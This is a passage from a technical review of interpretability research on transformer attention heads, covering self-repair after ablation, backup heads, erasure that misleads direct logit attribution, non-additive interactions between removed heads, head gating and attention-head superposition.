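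A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron restored at least 10% of one late head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary from token to token. Across the tokens on which L10H11 was most strongly repaired, no neuron was among the top ten more than 16% of the time. A researcher therefore can't deal with anti-erasure by freezing the same neurons on every text.

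Looking only at the most helpful neurons also makes the process seem simpler than it is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the final layer's neurons change slightly when a head is removed, in both directions, and that most of these changes cancel out. The most helpful neurons' combined gains can therefore exceed the layer's net repair.

Erasure is a problem for direct effects as well as for ablations. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe a head whose direct effect looks important even though later heads remove most of its output. Their model, GELU-4L, has four layers of eight heads. To see how much of a head's output $b$ survives in a later stream vector $a$, they used the projection ratio:

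$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention (layer 2, counting from zero) reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically erased 90.7% of the output. Janiak and colleagues then removed L0H2's output from the input to these heads' values. The ratio now stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to L0H2's output and weren't writing the opposite by coincidence.

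Direct logit attribution still counts L0H2's original output in full. On 30 samples of training text, the erasing heads' direct effects cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. Analysing L0H2 alone would therefore overstate its net contribution.

Janiak and colleagues built some examples to show how misleading this can be. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and L0H2's direct effect favours "bottom" over "top". If that effect depended on the sentence, it should change when the input changes. It stayed about the same when they gave the head 300 unrelated texts, so the head favours "bottom" regardless of context. Four other heads with large direct effects on their test prompts did change strongly in the same test.

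So a difference between a head's direct effect and the effect of ablating it doesn't show which measurement is wrong. Ablation understates the head's role in the intact model when a backup takes over, and the direct effect overstates it when a later component erases the head's output. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct effects with activation patching, and testing on prompts with different right answers so that a constant preference for one token averages out. Their evidence covers one head in one small model, and they don't claim that most heads behave this way.

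### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a set of factual statements. To complete one prompt, for example, the model must name the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on another prompt and recorded how much each later layer then added to the logit of the model's top prediction.

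McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct effect implied, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less. The paper is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they admit the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows and the model still ends up worse off.

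To measure the overall response, they summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared this sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The response was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later changes restoring about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between the sum and the ablated layer's direct effect was nearly linear, with a slope below 1 for every layer past the thirteenth, so compensation was incomplete on average. The norm's scale was frozen in these measurements, so rescaling can't account for the 70%.

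The source of the repair depends on which layer is ablated. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention matter more. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the response comes from MLPs erasing less, so the name "Hydra effect", which suggests new heads taking over, fits this case poorly. The response was also most predictable at this layer, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later changes.

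McGrath and colleagues replaced whole layers, so they couldn't tell which heads inside a layer compensate, or whether the same ones do so on different prompts. Replacing all the heads in a layer also disturbs the model much more than removing one. It was therefore unclear whether the model compensates as much for the loss of a single head, and whether it does so outside lists of facts.

### Repair on ordinary text

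Rushing and Nanda took up both questions. They removed the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of The Pile, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compared the head's direct effect with the fall in the correct token's logit. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. They found the same in other sizes of Pythia and in other model families, including GPT-2 and Llama, mostly for heads in later layers. They again focused on the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, to make sure they were measuring repair of what a head normally does.

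Repair was usually partial. Even for the heads with the most repair, ablation caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit, averaged over the text.

In Pythia-410M, heads L22H11 and L20H6 are repaired on average, but the amount varies by token, from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect. When repair exceeds the direct effect, the model does better on that token without the head. L20H14 has substantial direct effects, but they have no clear relationship with the effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda reject simple rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired" because these don't fit their data. One therefore can't correct an ablation result on a particular text by dividing it by the average unrepaired share.

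Repair by later components may be less of a problem for finding circuits. On most tasks, a few heads matter far more than the rest, so a very important head will usually still stand out after losing a good part of its measured effect. Borderline heads are more likely to be misjudged, because whether they are included may depend on how much of their effect later components restore. On narrow tasks, repair can be so nearly complete that even an important head disappears from the ranking.

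Later parts of the model may not make up for some heads. Rushing and Nanda say, on anecdotal evidence, that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, which would make them easier to study. But this evidence is hard to interpret for previous-token heads, because their output matters mainly through the keys of later heads. They have little direct effect, so by this definition there is little to repair. If another head restored the information that an induction head needs, removing the previous-token head would do less damage downstream, but that wouldn't count as repair.

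### Why would a model do this?

Nobody ablates heads in normal use, so a spare head seems like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that spare heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of the network's numbers to zero. A model trained this way has to predict well with parts missing, so it might learn not to rely on a single head.

Dropout can't be necessary, though, because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. Those models also differ from GPT-2 in other ways, such as using separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so we can't attribute the weaker suppression to the lack of dropout. Another explanation, which McGrath and colleagues call conjecture, is that training occasionally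 damages parts of a network by accident and so favours networks that can cope. Nobody has shown that such damage happens often enough to matter.

Damaging a model's input is roughly comparable to removing a head. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still gave the right continuation, although they had never been trained on corrupted sequences. After extra training on moderately corrupted sequences, accuracy fell to 50% only when 90% of positions were corrupted, compared with 40% before. Models can therefore become robust to this kind of damage without being trained for it.

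Garg and Beck also removed four, six or all eight heads of one layer, and accuracy, averaged over the choice of layer, stayed close to its usual level. This fits with self-repair but doesn't demonstrate it, because other layers may have been doing the same work all along, so that nothing had to change after the removal. An average over layers can also hide one layer that matters. Garg and Beck treat recovery from a corrupted input as a separate problem from compensation for a missing head.

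A more general explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, under which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream. If several heads can copy a name, the earliest one adds it when it is missing, and the later ones then have nothing to add. Removing the early head leaves the name missing when the stream reaches the later heads, so they add it instead. On this view, a backup head is an ordinary head whose contribution is usually made earlier by another, so there is no need to explain why a model would have heads specifically for backup.

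Rushing and Nanda report some evidence for this:

- On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when nobody has removed anything.
- When the backups receive the stream that the name movers normally read, they start moving names. This skips everything in between, including the name movers' own output.
- Some heads contribute less when their own output is already in their input. L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium has a smaller direct effect after researchers add three times its output to the stream it reads, as if that output marked the job as done.

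The last result doesn't hold for every head, since other heads contribute more under the same treatment. The iterative inference hypothesis also fits poorly with computations that need particular heads in a particular order. In the Mary and John task, the S-inhibition heads must act before the name movers' attention is computed, so a later head can't easily replace them. Iterative inference seems more plausible for late heads that write predictions than for heads that prepare information for other heads.

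If later layers revise the output of earlier ones, they should do so in an intact model too, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that they do. The paper measures the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the stream, counting each layer's attention and MLP together, over about 100,000 tokens. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. In the affected models, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly near zero or positive. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added.

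The pattern is learned during training. It was missing from OLMo 7B after 5% of training, began to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger. In causal tests, the strength of the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion to the size of the previous layer's contribution. The paper calls this "propose-and-reject" because one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit.

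Such corrections would produce self-repair automatically, because removing a contribution also removes the correction it would have triggered. But the pattern appeared in only five of the seven model families, and the exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. It therefore can't explain the backup name movers or copy suppression in GPT-2 small, the best-studied cases of repair. The paper suggests that dropout may be why those two families lack it. If so, dropout would discourage this form of correction, whereas Wang and colleagues proposed that it encourages repair.

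Another possibility is that self-repair is an artefact of ablation, which puts the model in states it wasn't trained to handle. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, then found that part of the effect came from the arithmetic of layer normalisation. They warn that other instances may prove equally uninteresting once understood.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* has evidence against the broadest version of this idea, in which any strong disturbance would trigger the same response. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the task and changed the output. If the backups reacted to disturbance in general, removing these sets should also have brought them out, but it didn't. The score is the chance that a documented backup ranks above another head, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing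 the name movers gave 0.94, while removing the matched sets gave only 0.40. This supports a link between the backups and the name movers in particular, although it doesn't show that the link evolved to protect the model from damage.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that the link is always active. It treats an ablation as one point on a scale and asks what happens in between. The scale, $\lambda$, measures how much of a task signal a component carries. At 1 the component has its normal output, at 0 the signal is gone, and at −1 the component carries the signal for the opposite answer. The paper claims that a later component's contribution follows a straight line over this range:

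$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the later component contributes without the signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and the paper calls it a counterweight.

Both rows of the table at the start fit this formula with the same $\gamma$ of −0.7. A component that erases has an "own" value of 0, so it contributes −0.7 in the normal run and 0 when the signal is removed. A backup has an "own" value of 0.7, so it contributes 0 in the normal run and 0.7 when the signal is removed. The backup looks dormant in the normal run only because its own 0.7 and the signal's −0.7 cancel. It doesn't need to detect a failure or switch on, and halving the signal should already bring out half of its response.

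The main test had four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. When these neurons' signal was turned up and down, 68 of the 81 later components measured responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at settings of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at the half-strength settings with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Changes in the norm explained at most 4.5% of the response in this task.

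These results weaken the claim that compensation only exists once someone has broken the model. But they concern neurons more than heads, and the components came from a list chosen for their clear links to words about truth and falsehood. According to the paper, the intermediate tests show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the formula, all as counterweights. The response levels off beyond full inversion of the signal, so an ablation that pushes a component far outside its usual range can still have effects that the line doesn't predict.

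## Does removing several heads cost the sum of removing each?

If one head can make up for another, it is hard to predict the effect of removing both from the effects of removing each alone. Researchers first removed many heads at once to make models smaller. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, including *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, both from 2019. Researchers commonly found that they could remove many heads, sometimes most of them, with little loss in performance. Most of the evidence came from small transformers trained for the experiments or from variants of BERT, an older language model. There is less evidence for models like GPT and Llama.

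These results don't show that heads are independent, because pruning searches for a set of heads that can be removed together. If two heads do the same job, testing heads one at a time would list both as harmless to remove, but the pruned model works only if one of them remains.

### Interactions between two or more heads

Let $E(S)$ be the drop in a score, such as the logit difference, when one removes the set of heads $S$. The interaction of heads A and B is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

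$$I(A,B) = E(\{A,B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\})$$

This is also how much the effect of removing B grows once A is gone. If it is positive, removing both heads does more damage than the sum of removing each, as one would expect if either head can do the job alone. If it is negative, removing both does less damage than that sum, as when the heads carry out two steps of one process and losing the first step already makes the second useless.

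For larger sets, each subset $T$ has its own interaction, which is whatever its smaller subsets don't explain:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, E(R), \qquad E(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

For a single head, $I$ is the effect of removing it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* use this expansion. The expansion is an identity, so it holds for any model, but it has a term for every non-empty subset of heads. For eleven heads it has 2,047 terms, of which 11 are single effects and 55 are interactions between pairs.

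Testing every pair of heads can miss interactions among three or more. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to supply a point of logit difference. Removing one or two of them leaves the logit difference unchanged, but removing all three lowers it by 1. All the single effects and pair interactions are zero, so the three-way interaction accounts for the whole drop.

The size of the interaction also depends on the score used to measure the effects. Suppose the odds of "Mary" over "John" are 4 to 1, and removing either of two heads halves them, while removing both quarters them. The effects then add exactly in the logit difference, which is the log of the odds. But the probability of "Mary", counting only these two names, falls from 0.8 to 0.67 after one removal and to 0.5 after both, so the joint drop is 0.30 while the single drops add up to 0.27.

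### Two heads in the same layer

Heads A and B are a special case when they are in the same layer of GPT-2, because neither takes the other's output as input. If $z$ is the residual stream just after the attention layer, and $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of A and B, then zeroing A leaves $z - a$, zeroing B leaves $z - b$, and zeroing both leaves $z - a - b$. The joint change in the stream is exactly the sum of the single changes. This also holds when the heads' outputs are replaced with averages or resampled outputs, except that $a$ and $b$ are then the differences between the normal outputs and their replacements.

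Now let $\Psi$ stand for everything that happens afterwards, from this stream to the final score. (If the heads are absent at every position, $z$, $a$ and $b$ collect the vectors for all positions.) Substituting into the definition gives

$$I(A,B) = \Psi(z-a) + \Psi(z-b) - \Psi(z) - \Psi(z-a-b)$$

If $\Psi$ were linear apart from a constant, this would be zero. Any interaction between heads in the same layer must therefore come from the MLPs, later heads and norms that read the stream afterwards.

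*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves a formula for the interaction between a head and everything that bypasses it. The same steps work for two heads of a layer, as long as $\Psi$ is smooth:

$$I(A,B) = -\,a^\top \bar{H}\, b$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four streams. The interaction is small if the heads' outputs are small or if $\Psi$ is nearly linear over the parallelogram.

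The sign of the interaction depends on which way $\Psi$ bends. For the earlier neuron that outputs only the excess of its input over 5, removing either of the two heads that feed it lowers its output by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2, so the interaction is −2. If a neuron's output instead levels off at 1 and each head alone supplies enough to reach that level, removing one head changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is +1. So two heads can look like a chain or like backups even though neither responds to the other, as with rescaling by the norm.

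Heads in different layers can interact in the stream itself. Suppose A is in an earlier layer than B, and removing A changes B's output from $b$ to $b'$. Removing B subtracts $b$ from the stream if A is present and $b'$ if A has been removed. Just after B's layer, the interaction is therefore $b' - b$, the change in B's output caused by removing A.

This limits which heads can act as backups in the Mary and John task. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, and no name mover is in an earlier layer, so their outputs can't change when the name movers are removed. Four more are in layer 10 and can respond only to the name movers in layer 9. The last two, 11.2 and 11.9, are in layer 11 and can respond to all three name movers.

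A forum comment reports a test of GPT-Neo, an open model trained without dropout, on ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. Four heads in layer 6 attended as induction heads do. Removing heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 lowered the prediction error, while removing 6.1 raised it. Once 6.1 was gone, removing the other three raised the error too. This is an informal result on artificial text, and its author was unsure of the explanation. If the observation is right, later components must have used the three heads' outputs differently after 6.1 was removed, because heads in the same layer do not read each other's outputs.

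OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 are exceptions to the argument because of their output norms.

### The name movers and their backups

The best-measured interaction between groups of heads is still the one between the name movers and their backups. The results of *Conditional Co-Ablation* break down by group as follows, as drops from a margin of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
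| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all the heads in one group has a slightly smaller effect than the sum of removing each one. The joint effect exceeds the sum only when both groups are removed. If we treat each group as a single unit, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The paper reports that removing a random set of heads has a roughly additive effect, but gives no figures. If that result holds, removing many heads at once is not enough to explain the excess.

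The interaction also grows with each name mover removed. With all the name movers in place, removing one backup head lowered the margin by 0.046 on average. The average drop rose to 0.059 with one name mover removed, 0.083 with two and 0.102 with all three. For random heads, it stayed between 0.009 and 0.017.

### Searching for dormant backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they removed the name movers as a group and looked again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a general procedure. Given a set of heads $S$ that a researcher already considers important, it scores every other head $u$ as follows:

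1. Remove $u$ from the normal model and record the change in all the logits.
2. Remove $S$, then remove $u$ as well, and record the further change that $u$ causes.
3. Measure the size of both changes and subtract the first from the second.

A head scores high if it matters much more without $S$. A head that is important in both conditions gets no credit for that. To measure the size of a change $v$, the paper takes its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's normal probabilities $p$:

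$$V(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_t p_t\, v_t$$

This measure ignores any shift that all the logits share, and it needs no information about the right answer.

With the three name movers as $S$, seven interactions link a candidate head to them: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. Removing $S$ changes the candidate's effect on the logits by exactly the sum of these seven. The procedure measures the sum without measuring each term, so it needs only two runs per candidate, plus one with $S$ removed and a normal run for reference. However, interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

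The paper also proves that measurements of single heads in the normal model can miss a backup completely. Let $q$ be 1 while the name movers work and 0 once they are gone. Let $c$ be the backup's activation, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 when one removes the backup. Suppose the logits are

$$\text{logits} = \text{base} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,c\,\big]\, w$$

where $w$ is the change in the logits that favours the right name. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $c$ is, so removing the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to $c$ is zero. A head that does nothing at all gives the same results. If the two heads also have the same activation, no score based on a head's activation, gradient and single ablation can distinguish them. Once $q = 0$, the bracket equals $c$. Removing the backup now costs all of $w$, while removing the useless head still costs nothing.

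This proves that such a case is possible, but real backups differ measurably from other heads in the normal model. GPT-2's documented backups attend from the last position to "Mary" 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do on average. Ranking heads by that attention alone places a documented backup above another head with probability 0.96, slightly better than the new method's 0.94. However, this ranking requires knowing in advance which attention pattern to look for.

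Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scores 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation, while the new method scores 0.94 and 0.97. But only four of the eight documented backups are among the new method's top eight heads, and six are in its top twenty. Some of the other top-ranked heads may be real backups missing from the original labels. In the freezing test from the previous section, holding the new method's top eight heads at their normal outputs removed a further 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups.

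To check whether the norm could produce these results by itself, the researchers repeated the test with every norm's scale frozen. The ranking improved from 0.94 to 0.98. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to slightly negative. Rescaling therefore doesn't explain what distinguishes the backups from other heads. But the control tested only the ranking, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 1.30 and 0.67 passes through the norm.

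Evidence from other kinds of head is less clear. The paper also removed S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small and compared its scores with how much each remaining head compensated for the removal. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, counting those on name movers, but averaged only 0.12.

The researchers also tested eight other models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then the ten heads with the highest scores, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated tokens. Removing the ten highest-scoring heads did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing random sets of ten. But in three of the models, removing the ten heads with the largest single effects did even more damage. The researchers didn't compare joint effects with sums of single effects, so the test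 doesn't show that removals in these models are non-additive.

### AND, OR and ADDER

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such dependencies with terms from digital logic. They look at a component, the receiver, and the connections through which it reads the outputs of earlier components. In an AND relation, the receiver needs all of its inputs. In an OR relation, any one is enough. In an ADDER relation, each input contributes separately. If two inputs are together worth 1 point of the score, the pure cases look like this:

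| Relation | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Interaction | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column refers to the reverse experiment, which starts with a run on an altered text and restores a single input to its normal value. Removal, which corrupts part of a normal run, reveals AND relations and misses OR relations, and restoring does the opposite. Chen and colleagues therefore search for important connections both ways. They classify a connection as AND if they find it only by removal, OR if they find it only by restoring, and ADDER if they find it by both.

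To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. OR relations almost always joined heads with the same known function, while AND relations typically joined heads with different functions.

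OR relations help explain why a circuit can pass one test and fail another. If a circuit includes only one of two interchangeable heads, it reproduces the model's behaviour when run alone, because one is enough. But deleting that circuit from the model does little harm, because the other head remains. A search's order or random starting point can affect which of the two heads it finds. Chen and colleagues ran searches with 30 random seeds and found that the circuits varied more when the search used only removal than when it used both methods.

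The labels are reliable only if both searches are equally strict. If the removal search keeps more connections than the other search, some ADDER connections are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues made the two circuits about the same size to address this. That is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee correct labels. The labels also apply to connections rather than heads, so one head can be part of an AND for one receiver and an OR for another, and removing the head cuts both connections. Some pairs fit none of the three types, such as the GPT-Neo heads, whose removal helps in one condition and hurts in the other.

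### The interaction inside a single patching score

Even the effect of removing a single head contains an interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares two ways to measure a head's effect. Resample ablation runs the model on the original text but replaces the head's output with its output on a second text. The other method runs the model on the second text, restores the head's output from the original text, and records the gain. If heads acted independently, the two results would match. The removal effect minus the restoring effect is the interaction between the head and everything else in the model that differs between the two texts.

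For the Mary and John task, the paper used 1,000 pairs of texts, in which the second text has three unrelated names. These are some of the average effects on the logit difference:

| Head | Role | Removing | Restoring | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | +1.24 |
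| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | +0.37 |

Head 9.9 has the largest restoring effect of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by removal. Removing head 9.6 improves the model's performance, even though restoring it also helps a great deal. Removing induction and S-inhibition heads has a large effect, but restoring one of them alone achieves almost nothing because they prepare information that other heads use. A study that used only removal would therefore underrate name movers such as 9.9 and 9.6, while restoring alone would miss most of the heads that direct the name movers' attention.

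The choice of texts affects how much the methods disagree. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 when the second text used unrelated names and 0.92 when it swapped the two names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. The curvature formula helps explain why the choice matters, since a smaller difference between the texts usually means smaller changes in the head and in everything around it.

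The cause of an interaction can't be inferred from its sign. The strongest negative interaction between an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies it is −0.50, between 8.6 and 5.5. But 8.6 also has an interaction of +0.63 with 10.7, and these two aren't backups for each other. Removing 10.7 normally raises the score by 1.25, but only by 0.62 when 8.6 has also been removed, so the interaction is positive because 10.7 does less harm without 8.6.

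In the same measurements, the documented backup heads differ in how much their effects change when the name movers are removed. Removing head 10.2 lowers performance by 0.05 in the normal model and by 0.31 once the name movers are gone. Head 11.2 switches from harmful to helpful, with effects of −0.36 and +0.24. For four of the eight, however, the interaction with the name movers is below 0.03 in size. Two of these, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond because they are in layer 9, but the other two, 10.1 and 10.10, could have responded to the name movers in that layer. This experiment replaced the name movers' outputs with resampled ones, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages and *Conditional Co-Ablation* used zeros, so how much a head acts as a backup may depend partly on the replacement.

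Interactions between heads can be strong enough that removing more heads does less damage. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the documented circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads replaced in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The effect of replacing the other 118 heads changes sign depending on the state of the circuit. It lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been replaced. The interaction between the two groups, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, is −2.52.

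Non-additivity also occurs on another task and between MLPs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Removing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Other pairs of early MLPs had negative interactions.

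### Adjusting all heads at once

Since measuring every subset of heads is impossible in a large model, Nam and colleagues adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then train the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task while keeping its weights fixed. A head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value, so they fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0.

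A head whose gate stays high in both fits is facilitating, meaning it helps with the task. A head whose gate stays low in both is interfering. A head whose gate moves whichever way each fit pushes it is irrelevant. Nam and colleagues checked the labels by switching gates on and off one after another. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right text, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads barely changed it.

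They then repeated the fits with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The labels often changed from one seed to the next:

| Task | Heads facilitating in every fit | Heads facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

The ranges cover the four models. For syntax, most heads can be part of a set that is good enough, but hardly any belong to every such set. Widespread OR relations would produce this pattern, because once a fit happens to keep one of several interchangeable heads, the others become irrelevant. Mathematics needs a larger and more stable core of heads. Some of the variation may come from gate training rather than from the model, because different fits can stop at different solutions of similar quality. Either way, a label from a single fit describes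 a head's role alongside the particular heads that the fit kept.

Groups of heads can be separable even when the roles of individual heads shift. Nam and colleagues trained gates to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fail at tasks it had to infer from examples but still do the same tasks from written instructions. They trained the gates on five simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and tested them on a sixth, where accuracy with examples fell to zero but the model could still follow instructions in most cases. The reverse also worked, though how well the two abilities separated varied by task. For turning singular words into plurals, gates that disabled instructions lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Gates that disabled examples lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%, so the two abilities seem to share some heads for this task.

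## Is a single head the right unit to study?

Even though the heads' outputs add, one head can do unrelated things on different texts, and several heads can each do part of one thing. A label such as "name mover" can therefore wrongly suggest that a head has one job and that no other head shares it. Researchers use the term attention-head superposition when a single head could carry out a behaviour, because it needs only one attention pattern and one output map, but the model spreads it over several heads that also serve other behaviours.

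A head's weights aren't enough to determine what the model can do, because a weight of zero may only mean that another head already performs that function. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights of their one-layer models to those of a regression on correlated variables, where different sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions.

### A rule that takes two heads

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan built a toy model of superposition, which they describe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences of tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". With numbered tokens, two such rules might be:

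- after a 0 somewhere earlier, 1 is followed by 4
- after a 0 somewhere earlier, 2 is followed by 5

One head can't learn both rules in the obvious way, by attending back to 0 whenever the current token is 1 or 2. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that the head's values and output matrix receive only the token it attends to, so they lack half of the information, the current token. The head therefore raises 4 and 5 together whether the current token is 1 or 2, just as a head that attended to "keep" had to raise "bay" after "in". When the data contained more of these conflicting rules than the model had heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads.

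At first nobody knew how the heads managed this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gives the answer for a simpler model, in which two heads can handle a large number of such rules without error:

1. Head A always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would complete the rule (4 after 1, 5 after 2).
2. Head B attends to 0 if it is present, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, B attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of A's output.

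The update reports no ablations, but their effects follow from the algorithm. If A raises the logit of 4 by $c$ when the current token is 1, and we ignore layer norm, the two heads together change that logit as follows:

| Heads in place | 0 appeared earlier | 0 did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $+c$ | 0 |
| B only | 0 | $-c$ |
| A only | $+c$ | $+c$ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tests only texts that contain the rule will conclude that B is useless, because B writes nothing there and removing it changes nothing. But without B, the model predicts 4 after every 1. Inspecting A alone is also misleading, because the condition about 0 exists only in the combination of the two heads. On its own, A appears to have learned that 4 follows 1, which is false in most of the data.

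In both columns, removing the two heads together changes this logit by exactly the sum of the two separate changes, so a test for interactions would find none. The effects on prediction error are not additive. On texts without a 0, all next tokens are equally likely, so removing either head makes a correct prediction wrong, and removing both makes it correct again.

Trained models are less tidy than this because their heads divide the rules between them, so each head presumably predicts for some rules and cancels for others. Once the researchers understood the algorithm, they also became unsure whether to call it "superposition", at least in the strict sense of features stored as directions. The two heads compute an if-then rule together, which is different from fitting many behaviours into too few heads.

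A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), comes closer to squeezing several heads into fewer. It had to reproduce the combined output of five artificial heads by mixing their attention patterns and output maps into only two heads. It succeeded when the output maps were sparse (mostly zeros) but generally failed when they were dense. The model was given the five attention patterns, so the experiment doesn't show that real heads could produce the mixed patterns from queries and keys.

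### Heads with several roles

To see what a head does outside a chosen task, one has to look at a wide range of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for this and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. They revisited an early head that earlier work had studied because it helps to compute the width of a line of text. It turned out to do three things:

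- From a newline, it attends to an earlier newline, which was the known behaviour.
- From the second part of a long word, it attends to the first, for example from "ability" to "interpret".
- From the last three digits of a year, it attends to the "1" before them, for example from "776" to "1".

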